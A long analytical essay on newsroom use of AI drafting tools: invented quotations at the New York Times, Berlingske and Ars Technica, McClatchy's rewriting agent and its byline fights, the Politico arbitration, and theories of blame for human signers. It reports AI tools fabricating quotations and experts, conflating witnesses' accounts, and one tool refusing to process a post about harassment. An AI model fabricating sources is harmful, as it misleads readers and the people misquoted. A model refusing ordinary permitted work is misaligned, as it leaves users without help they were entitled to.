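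The team also found that Pangram flagged at least one longer quotation as AI-written in 24% of the articles it labelled as AI-written and in 3.4% of those it labelled as human-written. The Calexico Chronicle, for example, ran a story that seemed to be human-written but included a quotation about shade on school campuses that seemed to be AI-written. The newspaper probably copied the quotation accurately from a statement that somebody had used AI to write, so a reporter who checked it against the statement would have found that the words matched.

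### How false quotations got into print

The New York Times's Canada bureau chief used an AI tool to find Pierre Poilievre's latest public remarks, and the paper's story about him included an invented quotation. Cyca (2026), in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, quotes the paper's explanation that the tool returned links to a video of a speech along with what looked like transcribed quotations. An invented quotation ought to be one of the easier errors to catch, because the person either said the words or didn't, and in this case the source was close at hand. But the link probably made the false words more convincing, since they appeared to come with a source.

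The bureau chief or an editor could have caught the error by watching the video. The paper's policy requires editors to review anything produced with AI, but an editor who didn't know that a tool had supplied the quotation would have had little reason to doubt it. Poilievre had only proposed letting constituents petition to remove politicians who switch parties. The invented quotation demanded that such politicians resign "tonight", which is the sort of thing an opposition leader might say.

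The story appeared on 14 April 2026. The next day a reader called Iris, who had no access to the newsroom, replied to the bureau chief's Bluesky post about it. Iris had looked up Poilievre's speeches from March, could not find the remark, and asked where it came from. The paper corrected the story on 1 May, 16 days after Iris's reply, and explained the delay by saying that the bureau chief did not use Bluesky regularly. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* notes that the false quotation also ran on page A7 of the print edition, where it could not be changed.

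The Times already bans AI-written articles, but the ban did not prevent this mistake, because the reporter used the tool for research and copied its answer into the story. In TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*, Zach Seward of the Times calls the published article a "red line". The paper later emailed its freelance contributors about what they must not submit, according to CJR, although a staff member had made this mistake. The same article mentions smaller errors at McClatchy's Sacramento Bee, where AI-assisted evening roundups mixed up the days of the week.

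In May 2026, the Danish newspaper Berlingske published a story with a seven-paragraph section filled with experts and quotations that an AI tool had invented. Someone had meant to have the tool summarise what experts said in an earlier Berlingske article, but the article never went into the tool. An editor reading only the draft would have seen nothing unusual, because the text didn't show that the source was missing.

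The journalist could have caught the error by opening the earlier article, which was in the paper's archive. An editor could have caught it by asking where the experts came from, as could whoever wrote the earlier article, on reading the new one. Tobitt does not report who noticed. Such errors often come to light when the people misquoted complain, but these experts did not exist. Berlingske deleted the section, corrected two other quotations and suspended the journalist. Its editor-in-chief, Tom Jensen, said the case broke the paper's rules that AI must not write articles and that a journalist must process whatever an AI tool returns.

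Ars Technica, a technology news site, withdrew a story with false quotations that two people had signed. According to the reporter's account, published by Aftermath, an AI tool had refused to process a blog post because it described harassment, so the reporter pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why. Paraphrases from that exchange ended up in the reporter's notes as quotations. The reporter was ill and rushing to finish, and did not compare them with the post. The co-author, Kyle Orland, trusted the reporter to quote accurately, which was reasonable between colleagues but meant that neither of them checked the quotations. The reporter said that humans had written all of the text, so an audit like Russell's would probably have counted the story as human-written.

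Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland, wrote a blog about journalism without a co-author or editor. He used AI tools to summarise reports and then wrote from the summaries. A journalist at the Dutch newspaper NRC, which Vandermeersch used to edit, found unverifiable quotations in 15 of his 53 posts, Tobitt reports. Vandermeersch had noticed AI-generated quotations in two of the posts in late 2025 but did not correct them until NRC published its findings in March 2026.

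## Whose name goes on the story: newsroom AI policies and the McClatchy dispute

The New York Times and Ars Technica reporters whose stories contained false quotations had at least chosen to use an AI tool. At McClatchy, a chain of about 30 American newspapers, managers used AI to rewrite reporters' finished stories and wanted to put those reporters' names on the new versions.

### How the "content scaling agent" works

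McClatchy's tool, the "content scaling agent" or CSA, runs on Anthropic's model Claude. TheWrap's *More Stories, More Inventory* describes it from screenshots and accounts of a staff meeting on 17 March 2026. The user enters the web address of one or more McClatchy stories and picks up to five target audiences, and the tool writes a new version of 200 to 1,500 words. It can also write a bulleted summary, a script for a short video, or an explainer with phrases suited to Google search. In April, the Miami Herald published a story of nearly 1,100 words on whether Publix supermarkets would retire the scales on which customers weigh themselves. Eight days later, it ran a 212-word version in bullet points.

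The short versions that reporters check at Bergens Tidende only have to preserve a story's main point, but McClatchy's tool can change that point. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter at the Sacramento Bee and vice chair of its union, gave CapRadio, a public radio station, the example of a story about a local school district that the tool rewrites with a new headline and an angle for parents. Checking that version probably takes longer, because someone has to judge whether the new angle is fair as well as whether each fact is right.

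Eric Nelson, McClatchy's vice president of local news, told the March meeting, "We need more stories and we need more inventory." According to the tool's page for staff, humans must review whatever it produces before publication. Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026) reports that a company negotiator later wrote to the Bee's union that the CSA "does not add, change, or invent facts" and leaves journalists more time for original reporting. The tool may well save time on writing, but if it makes two extra versions of a story, somebody has to check three texts instead of one.

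### The rule on bylines

Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, explained the byline rule at the same meeting. Reporters whose union contract let them remove their names from a story could do so, and everyone else's name would stay on. The story would go ahead without the name, because the company owned the work. "We're going to do it anyway," Vetter said of reporters who refused, "but they're not going to get credit for it."

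Vetter argued mainly that the reporter had done the reporting, the tool was only reformatting it, and a label crediting AI would play down the reporter's work. At the Wichita Eagle and Raleigh's News & Observer, Vetter said, reporters had rewritten the drafts so heavily that they chose to sign them and saw no need to mention AI. A reporter who has done that has a good claim to the byline. Nelson argued that reporters' names would also show "authority" to Google, whose changes to its search results have greatly reduced publishers' traffic.

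Neither reason depends on whether the reporter has approved the text. A byline gives credit, but it also leads readers to think that the reporter stands behind the words. Vetter's rule would have let the company claim the reporter's backing by giving credit. Lange objected to this in Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026): "We don't want the public to think that we sign off on this." A newspaper can easily give credit without implying approval, as the Miami Herald does with its label.

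| Paper, spring 2026 | Reporters' rights over bylines | Label on versions written by the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Centre Daily Times, Pennsylvania | No union contract | "Reporting by" the reporter, "produced with AI assistance" |
| Miami Herald | Contract gives reporters control | "Produced using AI based on original work by" the reporter |
| Sacramento Bee | Contract lets reporters withhold their names in advance | "Edited by" a named editor, "story produced with AI assistance" |

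Readers of these papers got much the same product, but what they learned about it depended on a union contract they had never seen.

### The byline strike

Lange heard about the tool on 20 March, after managers had asked some of the Bee's reporters to work on it. TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI* reports that a week later, 31 of the union's 35 members wrote to management that they would withhold their bylines from anything the tool produced. They relied on a clause that lets reporters withhold their bylines in protest if they do so in advance. On 1 April the Bee's executive editor, Chris Fusco, confirmed that the paper would not put reporters' names on these stories.

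Using an editor's name instead has one advantage, since an editor can usually hold a story back and a reporter often can't. But the editor did not do the interviews, which is why Cleveland's rewrite desk sends its drafts back to the reporter. The Bee also kept asking reporters to review AI versions of their own stories, and Lange told CapRadio they were being "strong-armed" into editing them. So one person could check a story that carried another person's name. Some of the Bee's summaries credited only "The Sacramento Bee staff".

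Management at the Idaho Statesman, another McClatchy paper, tracks page views. Bryan Clark, an opinion writer and union officer there, told the Columbia Journalism Review that reporters feared falling behind if they kept their names off AI-generated stories.

Unions at the Herald, the Bee, the Kansas City Star, the Statesman and McClatchy's papers in Washington State filed grievances, which are formal claims that an employer has broken a union contract. They objected to the lack of notice. Many of the contracts require the company to warn the union before it brings in new technology, normally 30 days ahead, according to *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). The Bee's newsroom found out only because an editor asked a reporter to review an AI summary of the reporter's own story. Those 30 days would have given both sides a chance to settle who would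 check what, and under whose name, before anything ran.

Meanwhile the company was telling readers less. From 7 April, the explainers written for Google no longer came with an automatic AI disclaimer, so reporters had to add it by hand. That month McClatchy took down the public AI guidelines on the Herald's website. The Bee's published policy was still up, but in it the paper assured readers that its automated content did not use the kind of AI that can "hallucinate". The paper had probably written this about older software that fills in templates, and it was not true of a tool that runs on Claude.

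### The error in Sacramento

In April the Bee used the tool to produce a new version of its coverage of sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, who later resigned from Congress. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that a sentence in the new version merged the experiences of different women. Reporters who had worked on the original story reviewed this version before it ran, as company policy required, but missed the mistake. When someone noticed it, the paper removed the sentence without publishing a correction, apparently breaching McClatchy's policy.

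Greg Farmer, McClatchy's executive vice president of local news, gave a different account. He said that the paper's journalists had reviewed the article and "confirmed it was factual", and that the paper changed it shortly after publication because an editor thought it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a particular statement. If he is right, the sentence was ambiguous but not false, though nobody can settle this without seeing it. Even on his account, the change seems to have warranted a note, because an early reader could have connected a statement about an alleged assault with the wrong woman and would never have learned that the article had changed.

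Even if the Columbia Journalism Review is right, every detail in the merged sentence could have come from the original story and become false only when it was attached to someone else. Lange understood that the tool was "sandboxed", meaning it was supposed to use only the story it was given. That restriction should prevent some fabrications, but it doesn't stop a model from mixing up four unnamed people in the source.

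The case also weakens the idea that the reporter is the ideal person to check a draft. These reporters knew the women's accounts far better than any editor could, and they still missed the error. The Columbia Journalism Review suggests that the tool had added to their work, because they had to look for inaccuracies they would never have introduced themselves. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, two media researchers, call the time that newsrooms spend on this a "verification tax". One missed error can't show how often reporters miss them, and such errors are harder to count when a paper removes them quietly.

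### What the unions won before the layoffs

While negotiating a contract with its Pacific Northwest papers in January 2026, McClatchy had already declined to set a policy on correcting AI-created work, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026). The company also crossed out a sentence that allowed AI-created content only with human direction and editorial review, and suggested replacing "created" with "substantially created". Under that wording, if the CSA only reformats a reporter's work, as Vetter later argued, the company could say that AI had not substantially created the result and that nobody had to review it.

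Reporters at the Washington papers went on strike for a day in May over AI and pay. About a third of the union's members there earned less than $50,000 a year, its chair told OPB (*McClatchy newspaper reporters in Washington strike for higher pay, better AI regulations*, 2026). In July the Washington and Idaho papers ratified a contract. It bars the company from replacing staff with AI, using AI to impersonate journalists, and disciplining members for a chatbot's mistakes, Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s post-layoff future* (2026) reports. The last term would protect a reporter who had to review an AI version and missed a mistake from discipline by the employer, but readers who saw the reporter's name on the story could still blame them. In August the staff of the Centre Daily Times, who had by then unionized, won the right to withhold their bylines from AI-assisted stories without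 penalty.

### The layoffs

On 10 September 2026 McClatchy laid off more than 90 union members at 17 publications, about 40% of its NewsGuild workers, according to The NewsGuild's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026). That count excludes most editors and any cuts at the 13 papers without a union. The Miami Herald lost 20 union journalists and five managers, about a quarter of its newsroom. Patton (2026) reported in *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI* that some papers lost as much as 30% of their staff. The Centre Daily Times lost three of its five news reporters a month after its agreement on bylines.

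The company cut 10 of the Idaho Statesman's 18 reporters and three of its four editors, leaving eight reporters and one editor. Before the cuts, there were four or five reporters for each editor. If the Statesman's AI versions need an editor's approval, only one person there can give it.

Whether AI had anything to do with the cuts is disputed. Before them, McClatchy had defended its AI plans by pointing out that it had 35 more reporter positions than a year earlier, according to What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*. An unnamed person close to the decision told the New York Times that the layoffs were not about AI but about "business performance in some areas". Figures that executives gave at a November staff meeting, which Keierleber (2026) obtained for *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*, lend this some support.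 Over the previous year, the papers had lost 17% of their paying digital subscribers and 39% of their unique visitors. Losses like these might have led the company to cut staff even without AI.

But the same executives were presenting "Project Catalyst", a plan to place AI agents throughout the company and take "repeated tasks off of humans". Jeff Dorsey, the chief operating officer, said it would automate core and non-core functions and bring in cash to keep the business going. So the company intends AI to do some of the remaining work, even if AI did not cause the layoffs. Under the Bee's contract, AI cannot lead "directly" to layoffs, but Lange thinks the word "directly" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Clark, whom McClatchy laid off from the Statesman, said the union there would go to arbitration if the company used AI to replace members' work.

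The cause matters less for the stories' reliability than who is left to check them. The CSA works from the web addresses of published stories, and many of the people who wrote those stories have since left. An editor can still compare the original with the CSA's version. That might have caught the merged accounts in Sacramento, if the original clearly distinguished the women. But it means reading two articles closely to publish one, and some papers have few people to do it. The Bradenton Herald, for example, now has one editor and two reporters.

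### What published policies require

Few publishers have gone as far as McClatchy. The Columbia Journalism Review reported in July 2026 that most newsrooms with an AI policy explicitly ban generative AI for writing. In May 2023, Financial Times editor Roula Khalaf made an early promise of this kind in a letter telling readers that the paper's journalism would still be "reported, written and edited by humans" (quoted in Lokmat Times, *Our journalism will continue with humans, not AI*, 2023). The letter left some room for AI summaries, "always with human oversight". According to Talking Biz News, it also promised an internal register of newsroom experiments.

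The paper has rules beyond those in Khalaf's letter. Lohn and Simon (2025) interviewed 12 of its senior managers and describe its openness about AI as a mix of policy, process and practice. Lohn works for the paper. The paper's notice on the Harvard economist's column showed that it will publicly enforce its code, at least against an outside contributor.

The Guardian used to bar AI-generated text and images from direct publication outside exceptional circumstances. Since March 2026 it has allowed limited uses, such as transcribing audio, analysing parliamentary documents and suggesting image descriptions for screen-reader users, according to *As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths* (Bucy, 2026). Each use needs human oversight and explicit permission from a senior editor. The Guardian also requires all staff to take AI training, as *The Guardian updates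 its AI policies around training, trust and in-house tools* reports.

When nearly 500 journalists at the Guardian and the Observer went on strike in December 2024, managers allegedly used ChatGPT and Claude to suggest headlines and write some image descriptions, which had already been contentious there. Management disputes the details. If the allegation is true, AI was doing staff work when the fewest staff were there to check it.

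The Wall Street Journal puts AI-written "Key Points" on some articles. According to the label, which Roush (2025) quotes in *How the WSJ is using artificial intelligence*, an AI tool created the summary "based on the text of the article" and the Journal checked it.

The Washington Times goes much further and publishes whole articles under the byline "The Washington Times AI News Desk". AllSides' *How News Sources Are Using AI* (2026) quotes the newspaper's policy that all reports undergo "rigorous review and approval by our experienced editors and newsroom leadership". The newspaper also tells employees to discuss any use of generative AI with a supervisor or department head, who can approve or refuse it "verbally or in writing". A spoken approval may be fine for everyday work, but it leaves no record to check after an error.

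### Who checks, against what, and for how long

As the earlier sections showed, a check is worth much more when the reviewer knows the material, has the source, gets enough time and can stop the draft. The table below compares the policies on all of these except time. McClatchy's row describes its reported practice because the company took down its public guidelines.

| Newsroom | Who checks | Against what | Who can refuse |
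|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, AI summaries | Unspecified "human oversight" | Not stated | Not stated |
| The Guardian, limited uses | Unspecified human oversight | The paper's editorial standards | A senior editor, who must permit the use |
| Wall Street Journal, "Key Points" | A journalist | The article | Not stated |
| Washington Times, all reports | Editors and newsroom leadership | Not stated | The same people, who must approve |
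| BBC, AI-assisted stories | A journalist | Not stated | That journalist, who must approve |
| McClatchy, CSA versions | The reporters of the original story | Their own reporting | Editors; some reporters can withhold their names |

None of this wording sets a minimum checking time or a maximum number of drafts. Without such limits, a promise to check can mean little. Reuters, for example, requires journalists to verify AI-generated claims before publication, but Bucy also reports that it can publish some financial alerts in six to eight seconds. That might be long enough to compare one profit figure with a press release if the software displays them together, but not to check a summary of a council meeting. Bucy adds that traders quickly notice a wrong number, a safeguard that most political reporting lacks.

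Only the Journal's label identifies a specific text to check against. Checking is easier because there are only a few bullet points, with the source directly below them, and any subscriber can repeat the check.

The Guardian's senior editor has real power but uses it before the draft exists, so an editor who approves a transcription tool can't catch its errors at that stage. At the Washington Times, approval comes at the right stage, but the policy assigns it to "editors and newsroom leadership" in general. If an AI News Desk story turns out to be false, readers can't tell which of them approved it.

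These statements are written for the public, so they can reasonably leave out detail about sources and editors' powers. An internal manual could cover both, and working editors already know that they can hold a story. The lack of a rule on time is harder to defend. Such a rule would commit the publisher to a certain number of staff, and without one, a newsroom can cut its editors and keep its policy unchanged. Some newsrooms have no formal policy. In a survey of 448 newsrooms that the Reuters Institute cites, efficiency was the most common measure of AI's success.

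### Politico's products "outside the newsroom"

A newsroom could also avoid its own rules by deciding they don't apply to a product. Politico tried this argument in a union arbitration, where an outside arbitrator rules on whether an employer has broken its contract.

Politico had launched two AI products. One posted live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on its homepage. The other, Report Builder, let paying subscribers generate policy reports of about 500 words from Politico's archive. Nobody edited either product's output. The NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025) reports that one live summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook forbids, and that the company removed errors without following its usual correction process. Report Builder's output described Roe v. Wade,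 the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as still law. It also described lobbying by a nonexistent guild of basket weavers, according to Semafor's *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*.

The union contract required that any AI used in newsgathering comply with Politico's ethical standards and "involve human oversight". At the July 2025 hearing, the deputy editor-in-chief, Joe Schatz, admitted that some of Report Builder's output did not "reflect reality". But he argued that the tool sat "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff did not review its output (Roush, 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*). MediaPost's *AI Fail* quotes him as saying, "I would not publish this as an article because it's not an article."

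This argument has some merit. Nobody expects an editor to approve each page of search results on a newspaper's website, and a report that a subscriber generates on demand is in some ways closer to a search result than to a story. The contract also referred to newsgathering, not to everything the company might sell. But search results send readers to articles that somebody checked, whereas Report Builder wrote new sentences, put Politico's brand on them and cited its journalists' work as support. The argument is also partly circular, because the lack of editorial review is used to show that the reports were outside the newsroom and therefore did not need editorial review.

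The arbitrator ruled against Politico in November 2025. According to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that both products broke the contract because the company had provided neither the 60 days' notice nor the human oversight that the contract required. He wrote that if accuracy and accountability are the baseline, AI used in this way "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". The NewsGuild was the winning side, but Politico's leaders did not dispute its account. They told staff that they respected the decision and would honour the contract, according to a statement printed in Ponsford's *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (2025). The NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* reports that, after months of talks, Politico agreed to shut down Report Builder and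 not to bring back the live summaries.

The union won because the promise of human oversight was in a contract. A published policy usually gives nobody a right to a hearing, and the publisher can rewrite it. Clark said of the Miami Herald's policy, "they can change it anytime they like." Managers at the New York Times have been reluctant to put the paper's rule on human review in the union contract, saying they need flexibility as the technology changes. ProPublica's chief product and brand officer, Tyson Evans, told the Columbia Journalism Review that it was too soon to make guarantees in a contract that lasts several years. They may be right that a detailed rule would become outdated, but a rule that a person must read a story before it runs seems less likely to.

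McClatchy already faces the question of what counts as its newsroom. Its new websites, such as Crime Hunter and the college sports site Student Section, carry AI-generated articles and run on technology from Trend Hunter, a consumer-trends company that McClatchy bought in 2024. Trend Hunter's staff also have bylines on articles about dubious health trends on McClatchy's newspaper websites. The contracts that reporters won this summer protect their own work and names, but it is unclear whether the contracts give anyone the right to insist that articles like these be checked.

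## When it is fair to blame the person who signed

It may be unfair to blame the Sacramento Bee reporters who apparently missed an error in the AI version of their own story. They knew the material better than anyone, but they had not asked for the new version, and their managers decided how many such versions the paper would produce. Writers on automation have argued for decades about when the last person who could have stopped a mistake is to blame for it.

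### How blame reached the operators

Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone from accidents in which people shared control with automated systems. One was the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe cut off cooling water by mistake, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then stuck open and let more water drain out. The backup supply could not replace it because someone had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps.

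Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But they had misleading instrument readings, and the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe and told workers to test the valves in a way that cut corners. Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems but still wrote in its report that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

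Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, and the autopilot switched off, leaving control to pilots whose experience was mostly in monitoring automated planes. One pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the plane stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so the warning came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

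Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the failure can only count as the pilot's. The contracts that make clinicians responsible for errors in AI-drafted notes have a similar effect. If the software invents a prescription and the doctor misses it, under the contract this counts as a failure of review.

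Elish also discusses a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software misidentified her, and Uber's system had disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. The safety driver was looking down and did not brake. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors charged the driver in 2020, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

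The person closest to an accident does not always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technician had no way of seeing the fault, and that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced them to the manufacturer.

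### What this means for people who review text

Elish's cases show how an operator can be unfairly blamed, but not how often this happens. She chose them to illustrate the idea, relied largely on American press coverage, and wrote about public blame, not legal liability.

People who review text also usually have more control than the operators in these accidents. The Air France pilots had four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, with alarms sounding throughout. A reviewer can stop to compare a draft with its source or ask a colleague about it. The New York Times reporter who used an invented quotation could have watched the linked video first, and so had enough control over the outcome that the term "moral crumple zone" doesn't fit.

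A heavy workload can take that control away less obviously. A doctor with half an hour to sign thirty notes could check any one of them thoroughly, but not all thirty. When an error turns up later, the doctor looks careless, because that note was easy to check. Anyone who investigates errors one at a time will therefore tend to conclude that the signer was careless, even when nobody could have caught every error.

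### Whom observers blame in experiments

Experiments partly support Elish's account. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated counterparts when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both did, they blamed the human more. An escaped error always involves mistakes by both, since the model wrote it and the signer let it through.

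People also blame machines. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) ran two experiments on bail decisions with 200 people each. Participants blamed an AI and a human about equally for the same task, and expected both to justify their decisions. Perhaps people blame the human more than the machine mainly when the human could have corrected it, as a signer can.

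Signers may feel less responsible for work that AI drafted. *AI Workslop* (de Fine Licht, 2026) describes experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which people reported die rolls through a machine. Participants were much less honest when they could give the machine a vague goal instead of exact instructions. Those who lied were cheating deliberately, which most signers are not. But a reporter who asks a model to "draft the story" also gets sentences they didn't choose, and may not feel like the author of a false one.

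None of these experiments involved someone signing a text. Mock-juror studies of doctors come closer, though they are mainly about liability. It would be useful to know whether observers blame a signer less after learning that the signer had one minute to check each draft, because news reports of errors often leave out the signer's workload.

### Whether nobody can be responsible

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that in some cases it would be unjust to blame anyone at all. In outline, the argument runs:

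1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently.
2. Machines that learn change their behaviour in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict or control what they do.
3. When such a machine causes harm, there may therefore be nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible.
4. Society will keep using these machines because simpler ones can't do the same work.
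5. So there will be responsibility gaps, and they will become harder to ignore.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images and sometimes finds it in a healthy patient. In a footnote, Matthias dismisses the obvious solution of having an expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, in effect signing off. The program is for places with no expert available, and if every machine could have one, "nobody would need the machine in the first place."

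That is a poor description of an AI scribe. The doctor has just seen the patient and only needs to read what the model has written, not predict it. The second premise can therefore be true of the model without excusing the signer. However, Matthias also mentions supervision that is impossible "for economic reasons", which is much closer to the problem with AI drafts. If checking a draft takes as long as writing it, the tool saves no time. An employer who wants the full time saving has to accept less checking. But that is a person's choice, so somebody may be responsible for the harm after all.

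Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think the responsibility gap Matthias described is only one of several. The examples in the right-hand column apply their distinctions to sign-off.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom it is fair to blame | Several editors each reasonably rely on the others to check a quotation |
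| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain what happened to the people affected | A urologist can't tell her patient how psychedelic mushrooms got into a letter |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its actions to the public | A public hospital can't explain an error because the vendor keeps its software secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing harm is their job, and are able and motivated to do it | Managers buy a drafting tool for its speed and never ask who will check the drafts |

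Punishing somebody may close the first gap and leave the others open. Rebecca Green still would not have learned where the mushrooms came from if the Australian clinic had disciplined the urologist or if she had received compensation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore warn against relying only on new liability rules, or only on software that can explain its output.

They propose that at least one person involved in designing or using a system should understand what it can and cannot do, recognise that others may fairly hold them responsible for it, and be capable of meeting that responsibility. It is not enough for one person to have the knowledge and another to have the motivation. A newsroom could easily end up with a reporter who answers for a story without knowing how often the model invents quotations, while the product manager who does know answers for no story.

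### The case against a gap

Some philosophers, including Tigard in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, deny that the technology creates a responsibility gap. Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, summarises Tigard's argument as a claim that our existing ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Walton also cites Königs, who thinks the conditions for a gap are poorly specified and the supposed harms exaggerated.

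Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that responsibility gaps occur but deny that they are a new moral problem. A bridge can collapse without anyone being at fault, and society accepts this if the builders took every reasonable precaution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that deciding what counts as reasonable is the hard part, and that the experts who set the standard may be too easy on themselves. Their reply is convincing for AI drafts because newsroom policies set no minimum time for review.

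Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility*, arguing that AI produces too many responsible people, not too few. The argument starts with a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous to drive on. The parents are entitled to an explanation from him because he caused a kind of harm that every driver has a duty to guard against. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability, which requires no fault and can be met with a short explanation.

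If this is right, a doctor who signs a note with a dangerous error owes the patient an explanation, even if no doctor could have caught the error. Owing an explanation doesn't make the doctor blameworthy. The duty to explain also doesn't extend to everyone whose name is on a document. Kaitlin Durbin, for example, had done nothing to cause the Plain Dealer to publish the story under her name.

The sceptics are probably right that someone is nearly always answerable for an AI-drafted document, but the wrong person may still get the blame. Walton imagines a recruiter who uses software to rank job applicants. Unlike Elish's operators, who had too little control, she has plenty, since she can override the ranking. But the firm and its vendor have already settled what "high performer" means, and she never thinks to exercise her own judgment about that standard. Something similar can happen when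 an AI scribe leaves out "small talk". The doctor can restore any sentence, but the software has already applied somebody's idea of what matters in a visit.

Walton expects blame in such cases to run "downhill" to the most junior and replaceable person. This is plausible, but it rests on one invented case. Walton also discloses that AI models helped draft his paper, takes responsibility for its final form, and says he verified every claim and quotation. That is a fairly demanding standard for sign-off, and it is easier to meet for one paper than for 52 articles a day.

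In their column on the "accountability vacuum", also on AIhub, Medsker and Virmani trace part of the confusion to the word "autonomy". For Kant, it meant the capacity to give oneself moral law, which is why an autonomous being can be responsible. Engineers use it for a machine that runs without human direction. Software that drafts and files articles overnight is autonomous only in the engineers' sense, so its independence does not excuse the people who started it.

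### Five questions about the signer

These arguments suggest five questions to ask before blaming a signer for an escaped error:

1. **Could they have known?** The signer needs enough knowledge of the subject to recognise the error, or some reason to look it up.
2. **Did they have time to look?** What matters is the time for all the drafts they had to sign, not just the one that went wrong.
3. **Did they have access to the source?** A doctor may remember the visit, but an editor without the interview recording can't check a quotation against it.
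4. **Could they refuse?** They need the power to change the draft, hold it back or withhold their name, without risking their job.
5. **Did they choose the arrangement?** This includes the decision to use the tool, and the number of drafts they agreed to sign.

The first three questions come from Matthias's knowledge requirement, and the fourth from the control requirement. The fifth follows from Elish's cases, where people far from the control room or cockpit had shaped what the operators could do.

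If the first four answers are yes, it is fair to blame the signer. If any answer is no, the signer has an excuse, unless they freely created the problem. An editor who volunteers to approve 200 stories a day can't use lack of time as an excuse, just as a drunk driver can't use slow reactions. If an answer is only partly yes, the signer deserves partial blame, since someone who had just five minutes to check the work may still have used none of them.

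Durbin is an easy case, because all five answers are no. Peter Vandermeersch, who put unverifiable quotations in his own blog, had the reports he was summarising, had no employer setting a quota, and could choose whether to use AI. The Sacramento reporters are harder to judge. They could recognise the error and had access to their own reporting, but they had not chosen the arrangement, and their union described pressure to edit the AI versions. McClatchy's byline rule did not let some reporters elsewhere in the chain withhold their names. It is impossible to say how much blame the Sacramento reporters deserve without knowing how long they had for the review.

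We can't answer these questions from the error alone. As de Fine Licht argues about workslop, the same bad report could come from someone who made no effort or from someone who worked hard with too little time or training. He therefore separates whether it was wrong to pass on the work from whether the worker deserves blame. Passing it on is wrong if it puts a substantial burden on others that the worker could reasonably have avoided, but the worker may still have an excuse. So a hospital can call an error unacceptable and correct it without first deciding that the doctor who signed was careless.

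### When responsibility moves to the employer

When an answer is no, the next question is who could have made it yes. If the signer had no time, the person who could have changed that is whoever set the staffing and the number of drafts. If the signer had no source to check the draft against, it may be whoever configured the scribe to delete its recordings. If the signer could not refuse, it is whoever wrote the rule or threatened the consequences. An employer who gives a generalist a complicated cardiology summary to sign may be responsible if the generalist fails to recognise a mistake.

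The same questions then apply to that person. If a department head had no more choice about the budget than the signer had about the workload, responsibility moves up again, to whoever could have hired more people or accepted fewer drafts. In a newsroom, someone usually could have, because a publisher that can't afford more editors can still publish less. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reason similarly about the Uber crash. They assign some responsibility to the company, which chose to test unfinished technology on public roads, and to the Arizona authorities, who allowed the tests in order to attract technology firms.

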